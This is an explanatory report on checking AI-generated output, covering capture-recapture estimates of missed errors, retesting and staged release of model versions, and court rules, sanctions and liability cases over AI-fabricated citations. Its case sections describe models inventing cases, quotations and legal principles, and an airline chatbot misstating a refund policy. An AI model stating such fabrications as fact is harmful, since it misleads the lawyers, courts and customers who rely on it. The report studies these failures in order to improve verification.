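Capture-recapture estimates how many errors two reviewers both missed. Biologists devised the method to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) recounts that Petersen used it in 1896 for fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and notes that it works for any search by two or more people. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

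Suppose two reviewers separately read the same letters and find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, a detection rate of 60%. If that rate holds for all the errors, the 24 that the second reviewer found are 60% of the total, which is therefore 40:

total errors ≈ 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together, the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so they probably missed about four. Chapman's version, which corrects for small numbers, gives almost the same total:

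(30 + 1) × (24 + 1) / (18 + 1) − 1 = 39.8

With so few errors, the number missed could be anything from none to about nine.

This range assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent and that all errors are equally easy to find. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) calls dependence between the two lists the method's known weakness, and notes that the estimate is too low when some items are harder to find than others. If the letters also contained ten errors that neither reviewer could recognise, all three counts would stay the same, and the estimate would still be 40 when the true total was 50. The firm should therefore treat four as a minimum.

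False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), ecologists overestimate animal populations when faulty genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If three of the 30 errors reported by the first reviewer turn out to be correct statements, and the second reviewer did not report them, removing them lowers the estimated total from 40 to 36. The firm should confirm each reported error before calculating the total.

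The two searches must also cover the same letters. The firm's check and its reviewers can't currently serve as the two searches, because reviewers never see the letters that the check passed.

### Retesting and staged release

A new model version can change the results even if the firm changes nothing else. *Text2NGAC* tested the same single-model step on two versions of DeepSeek's model. With the newer version, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.5% on one set of documents and from 84.0% to 58.7% on another, but rose from 83.3% to 87.0% on a third.

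The firm should keep a fixed set of past requests with correct answers and repeat the full test after every change to the model, instructions, checks or documents. The example in the HALO paper uses 50 cases, which is enough to reveal a large drop in quality. But a version that makes no mistakes in 50 cases could still have an error rate of 6%, so the firm needs a much larger set to detect smaller drops. It should also repeat the planted-error test, because the new version may produce errors that its layers catch less often.

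HALO's next step is a staged release, in which the new version handles perhaps 10% of real requests, the old one handles the rest, and the software switches back if quality drops. At the invented firm, 10% is 1,000 letters a month. Labellers would have to check about 1,080 letters from each version to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that the escape rate had doubled from 2.1% to 4.2%. A one-week trial would probably miss such a change.

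Other figures change sooner. If the checking software stays the same and flags rise from 67 to 100 per 1,000 letters, the increase is probably not due to chance, and the firm can pause the release while it looks for the cause. The old version should keep handling letters that set a deadline until the new one has worked well on routine letters.

After launch, the *Multi-Layered Framework* recommends that people check 50 to 100 high-confidence answers a week. About 1.3% of the firm's unflagged letters are false, so a weekly sample of 50 would contain no false letters about half the time. Even if the rate doubled, more than a quarter of the samples would contain none. The firm should add up the results over several months instead of judging each week separately.

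Shoeibi and colleagues suggest different limits on unsupported claims for different kinds of work. Their hypothetical limits per 1,000 outputs are fewer than one in auditing, up to five in tax and up to ten in consulting.

### Tracing errors that escaped

When a client reports a wrong notice period, the firm needs to know which layer failed and how many other letters have the same fault. It can find out only if, for each letter, it has logged the model version, the instructions, the documents the software retrieved, the scores from the check and the reviewer's decision.

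Suppose a client complains, and the firm finds in the log that the letter passed the check because the software had used a superseded contract. The firm can search the log for every other letter based on a superseded contract and compare each letter with the current contract. If it finds 25 more false letters, it can write to those clients before their deadlines pass and so prevent losses.

Shoeibi and colleagues propose a standard incident record that covers what happened, who was affected, the cause, the immediate response and the lessons. They give a hypothetical limit of 24 hours for corrections in audit work. The invented firm should set its own limit based on how soon clients are likely to act on a letter.

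The firm then has to fix the cause as well as the letters. Here it would change the retrieval rule so that the software can use only the contract in force. It would also add the case to its fixed test set and put superseded contracts into some of its planted-error tests, so that it notices if a later update brings the fault back.

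## Legal and professional duties to check

Few laws specify how developers must train models to avoid falsehoods or which automatic checks deployers must run. Most existing rules require whoever uses the output to have a person review it. US courts have the most detailed rules because lawyers keep filing documents that cite nonexistent cases.

### Court rules on AI-assisted filings

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which many states copy, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports their arguments. An invented case is not law, so citing one can break the rule even though Rule 11 does not mention AI.

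A new rule of the federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit, in Denver, requires lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they break the rule, judges can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, affirm the lower court's decision or dismiss the appeal. Judges can also fine the offender or make them pay some of the opponent's legal fees. The court published its new rules on 20 November 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Tenth Circuit, *FRAP and Local Rules*).

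According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the court's September proposal covered documents prepared with AI and also required a human to check the legal analysis. Henderson's account of the final rule mentions only authorities and quotations. The court's clerk told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but the court kept receiving unchecked ones. Colorado Politics (2026) describes one such case. A lawyer asked ChatGPT for a 10th Circuit decision that supported an argument, and it supplied a plausible name and invented reasoning. The brief cited seven nonexistent cases, and the court considered whether to impose sanctions.

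Many lawyers oppose court rules on generative AI. The 5th Circuit proposed requiring lawyers to certify that they had either not used generative AI or reviewed all the text it generated, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* reported. Coale and Jindal, in *Fifth Circuit’s Proposed Generative AI Rule*, objected that the rule largely repeated existing duties and would lead to side disputes about the certificates. The court dropped the proposal in 2024. A wider attempt to write AI rules for the federal courts has also stalled, partly over the burden on lawyers and partly over how to define AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

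Lawyers face different requirements in different courts. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that filers in Connecticut's state courts must independently verify AI-generated citations and evidence, and can lose their case if they don't. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a state supreme court's rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

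### What counts as having checked

Courts differ on who must do the checking. The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, accepts review by "the filer or another human". The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires review by a person responsible for the document.

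In California, a lawyer must do the checking. The state's Court of Appeal decided *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* in July 2026, and Reason published long extracts from the decision. A lawyer had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal, who is not a lawyer, to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. The brief went to the court with fictitious quotations on central points.

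The lawyer blamed a communication error. The judges said his plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, because he never intended for himself or any other lawyer to read the cases. They also thought the quotations should have made him suspicious. The quotations stated exactly the principle he needed, and one supposedly came from the state's highest court 26 years earlier, yet he had not found them when he researched the same question for the trial court. He had to pay $1,500.

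Checking AI output with more AI does not satisfy the duty either. Daily Journal's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California case. A lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch errors, but 21 fake quotations still reached the court. This is an example of the correlated errors researchers have measured in AI judges. According to Mondaq's *California Court of Appeal Warns Against Attorney Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, the court held that the responsible lawyer must have "personally read and verified" every citation. The court imposed a $10,000 sanction and had copies of its opinion sent to the lawyer's client and the state bar.

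A lawyer who confirms only that a case exists has not done enough. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware judge (Will, 2026) dealt with a brief that contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. One day after the other side pointed these out, the lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have a personal financial stake in its success. That case is real, but it concerns someone's use of company funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

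The lawyer insisted that the authorities were real and complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. She also wrote in her order that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal, much less to an AI program.

Under these rulings, a proper check means opening each source and comparing it with the claim it is supposed to support. A court cannot easily see whether anyone did this, and a signed certificate does not prove it. Will therefore asked for more evidence, including a timeline of the lawyer's use of the AI tool, the instructions given to the paralegal, and an explanation of why the false statements had stayed in the brief.

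These rules cover court filings, so they do not apply to the invented firm's letters. If they did, the firm would break them, because nobody reads the letters that pass its automatic check. Reviewing every letter would cost the firm more than it saves. The courts' rules make no exception for that reason, partly because a false citation also wastes the judge's and the opponent's time and could lead to a wrong decision.

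### Responsibility within a legal team

Several people usually work on a brief, and the one who signs it may not have written it. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer in the Delaware case chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the tool he used. The firm had not approved the tool for general use. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. His knowledge of AI did not prevent an error that reading the cases would have revealed.

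Delaware's version of Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. In the Delaware Chancery Court, Will ordered Richards Layton & Finger to describe its AI policies and training, and how it had told the lawyer involved about them. In November 2026 she fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

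Lawyers from elsewhere often need a local lawyer to file with them, and courts have varied in how they treat these local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in Delaware's federal court in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them but spared the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. In another case, described by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a judge faulted local counsel for not supervising the lawyers who filed. That judge asked whether the lawyers had verified the text, whether they had promptly admitted and corrected the errors, and whether anyone had supervised them.

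Correcting errors promptly and honestly seems to matter a great deal. In August 2026, Choe-Groves (2026), a judge in Delaware's federal court, declined to sanction a lawyer who recognised how serious it was to file AI-drafted arguments without proper review. By contrast, the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* waited more than three months to withdraw the false quotations. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that fabricated quotations came from a draft he had filed by mistake, but did not disclose that AI had produced them. The Justice Department's ethics office found that he had intentionally broken his duty of candour.

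Penalties can go beyond these fines. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case over three filings with false citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the opponent's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Opponents don't always report every false citation, even though they have a strong motive to find them. In one case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misquoted its authorities, misstated their content or relied on courts whose decisions did not apply, while the other side's response pointed out one false quotation.

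### The number of cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It records who used the AI, which tool they used, what the court did and whether the filing invented a source or misrepresented a real one. Several outlets reported the database's total at different times: Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*, the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026).

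| Date | Cases worldwide | Cases in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | about 712 | not reported |
| April 2026 | more than 1,300 | about 800 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | not reported |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |

Henderson nevertheless reports that Charlotin found a decrease in such cases in 2026. He attributes it to greater awareness of hallucination and to better models.

The totals don't show a fall. The database grew by about 5.3 cases a day from late December to early June, and by about 5.0 a day from then to October. Roughly 640 of the 712 decisions in the first total (about 90%) dated from 2025, and the database added more than twice that number over the next nine months. But some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the number of new decisions could have fallen while the database kept growing. Sorting the cases by decision date would help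 settle this, although the most recent months would still be incomplete.

Even a real fall would be hard to interpret. Courts often rule long after the filing. In the Delaware case, almost ten months passed between the brief and the fine, so a decision in 2026 may reflect how a lawyer worked in 2025. The database also counts only fabrications that someone discovered. Nor would a fall show which layer had improved, since awareness may have led people to check more, or better models may have left less to catch, with lawyers checking no more carefully than before.

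### Duties outside the courts

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help judges interpret the law. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

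Article 14 does not generally require a person to read every output. The oversight has to match the risk, so sampling or monitoring may be enough for some systems. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The invented firm's letters about service contracts would probably not count as high-risk.

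The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile in July 2024. It lists "confabulation", meaning false content that a model states with confidence, among the main risks of generative AI. The profile recommends checking the sources and citations in a system's outputs both before release and during use, and warns against judging a system from a few anecdotes or narrow tests. Unlike the court rules, it covers measurement and automatic monitoring as well as human review. The profile is voluntary, although a deployer can commit to it in a contract. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework that the profile supplements, but the changes it listed, such as removing references to misinformation and climate change, did not concern confabulation.

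Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must state in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health provider has read and reviewed the message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

This gives clinics a reason to review messages, since many would rather send one without a warning. But the law doesn't set a minimum review time or require clinics to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. A clinician who skims a draft and approves it removes the notice that might have made the patient more careful. Article 50 of the AI Act has a similar exception. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial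 responsibility.

### Who answers for an error that reaches the user

A deployer generally cannot blame its software for false statements the software makes to customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered the case of a man whose grandmother had died and who was told by the airline's chatbot that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not allow applications after travel and refused the refund.

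Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal is a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit any deployer that sends answers straight to customers.

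Errors can also lead to a dispute between a supplier and its client. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to an Australian government department on a system that penalises welfare recipients. After both Deloitte and the department had accepted the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

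In each case, the organisation that passed on the error paid for it, and the model's developer paid nothing. The invented firm should expect to pay too if a client misses a deadline because of a wrong notice period. It might recover some of the money from its software supplier, but only if their contract allows it.

### The dispute over mandatory review

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Such policies make a flawed system look safe enough to use. When it fails, the blame falls on the employee who was supposed to catch the error rather than on the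 officials who bought the system and the company that built it.

Green wrote before chatbots were in wide use, about government algorithms such as those that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. But the experiments on programmers, doctors and radiologists described earlier support the same concern about generative AI. If a hospital gives a doctor two minutes to check each drafted message, the doctor's approval shows who will take the blame but is little evidence that the message is right.

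Supporters of a duty to check reply that a person who signs will check more carefully because they have something to lose. Without a named signatory, each person on the team can assume that someone else has checked, as happened in *Del Biaggio*. But the size of the incentive matters. If reading every authority in a brief took time worth $500 and the only penalty were a $2,500 fine, a lawyer who cared only about money would skip the reading unless the chance of a fine was above 20%. The 10th Circuit's power to dismiss an appeal is a much stronger threat, and for many lawyers the publicity is probably worse than the fine.

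There is little direct evidence that signing improves checking. The number of known court cases grew quickly in 2025 even though Rule 11 already made signers responsible, and the 10th Circuit's certificate is too new to have produced results. No experiment has compared reviewers who had to sign with reviewers who did not.

The reply is stronger for citations than for most other work. A lawyer can open a case and check whether it contains the quotation, so a penalty punishes someone who could have found the error. Green's objection has more force when the reviewer lacks the time, documents or authority to correct the output. He proposes that before relying on human oversight, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned.

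The invented firm could meet that standard with the planted-error test. If it made its reviewers sign each letter and disciplined them for every error that reached a client, it would punish them for 90 missed errors a month. They may have had no realistic chance of finding many of these in 12 minutes. Another 120 errors would reach clients in letters that no reviewer had seen, and whoever set the check's release threshold would be responsible for those.
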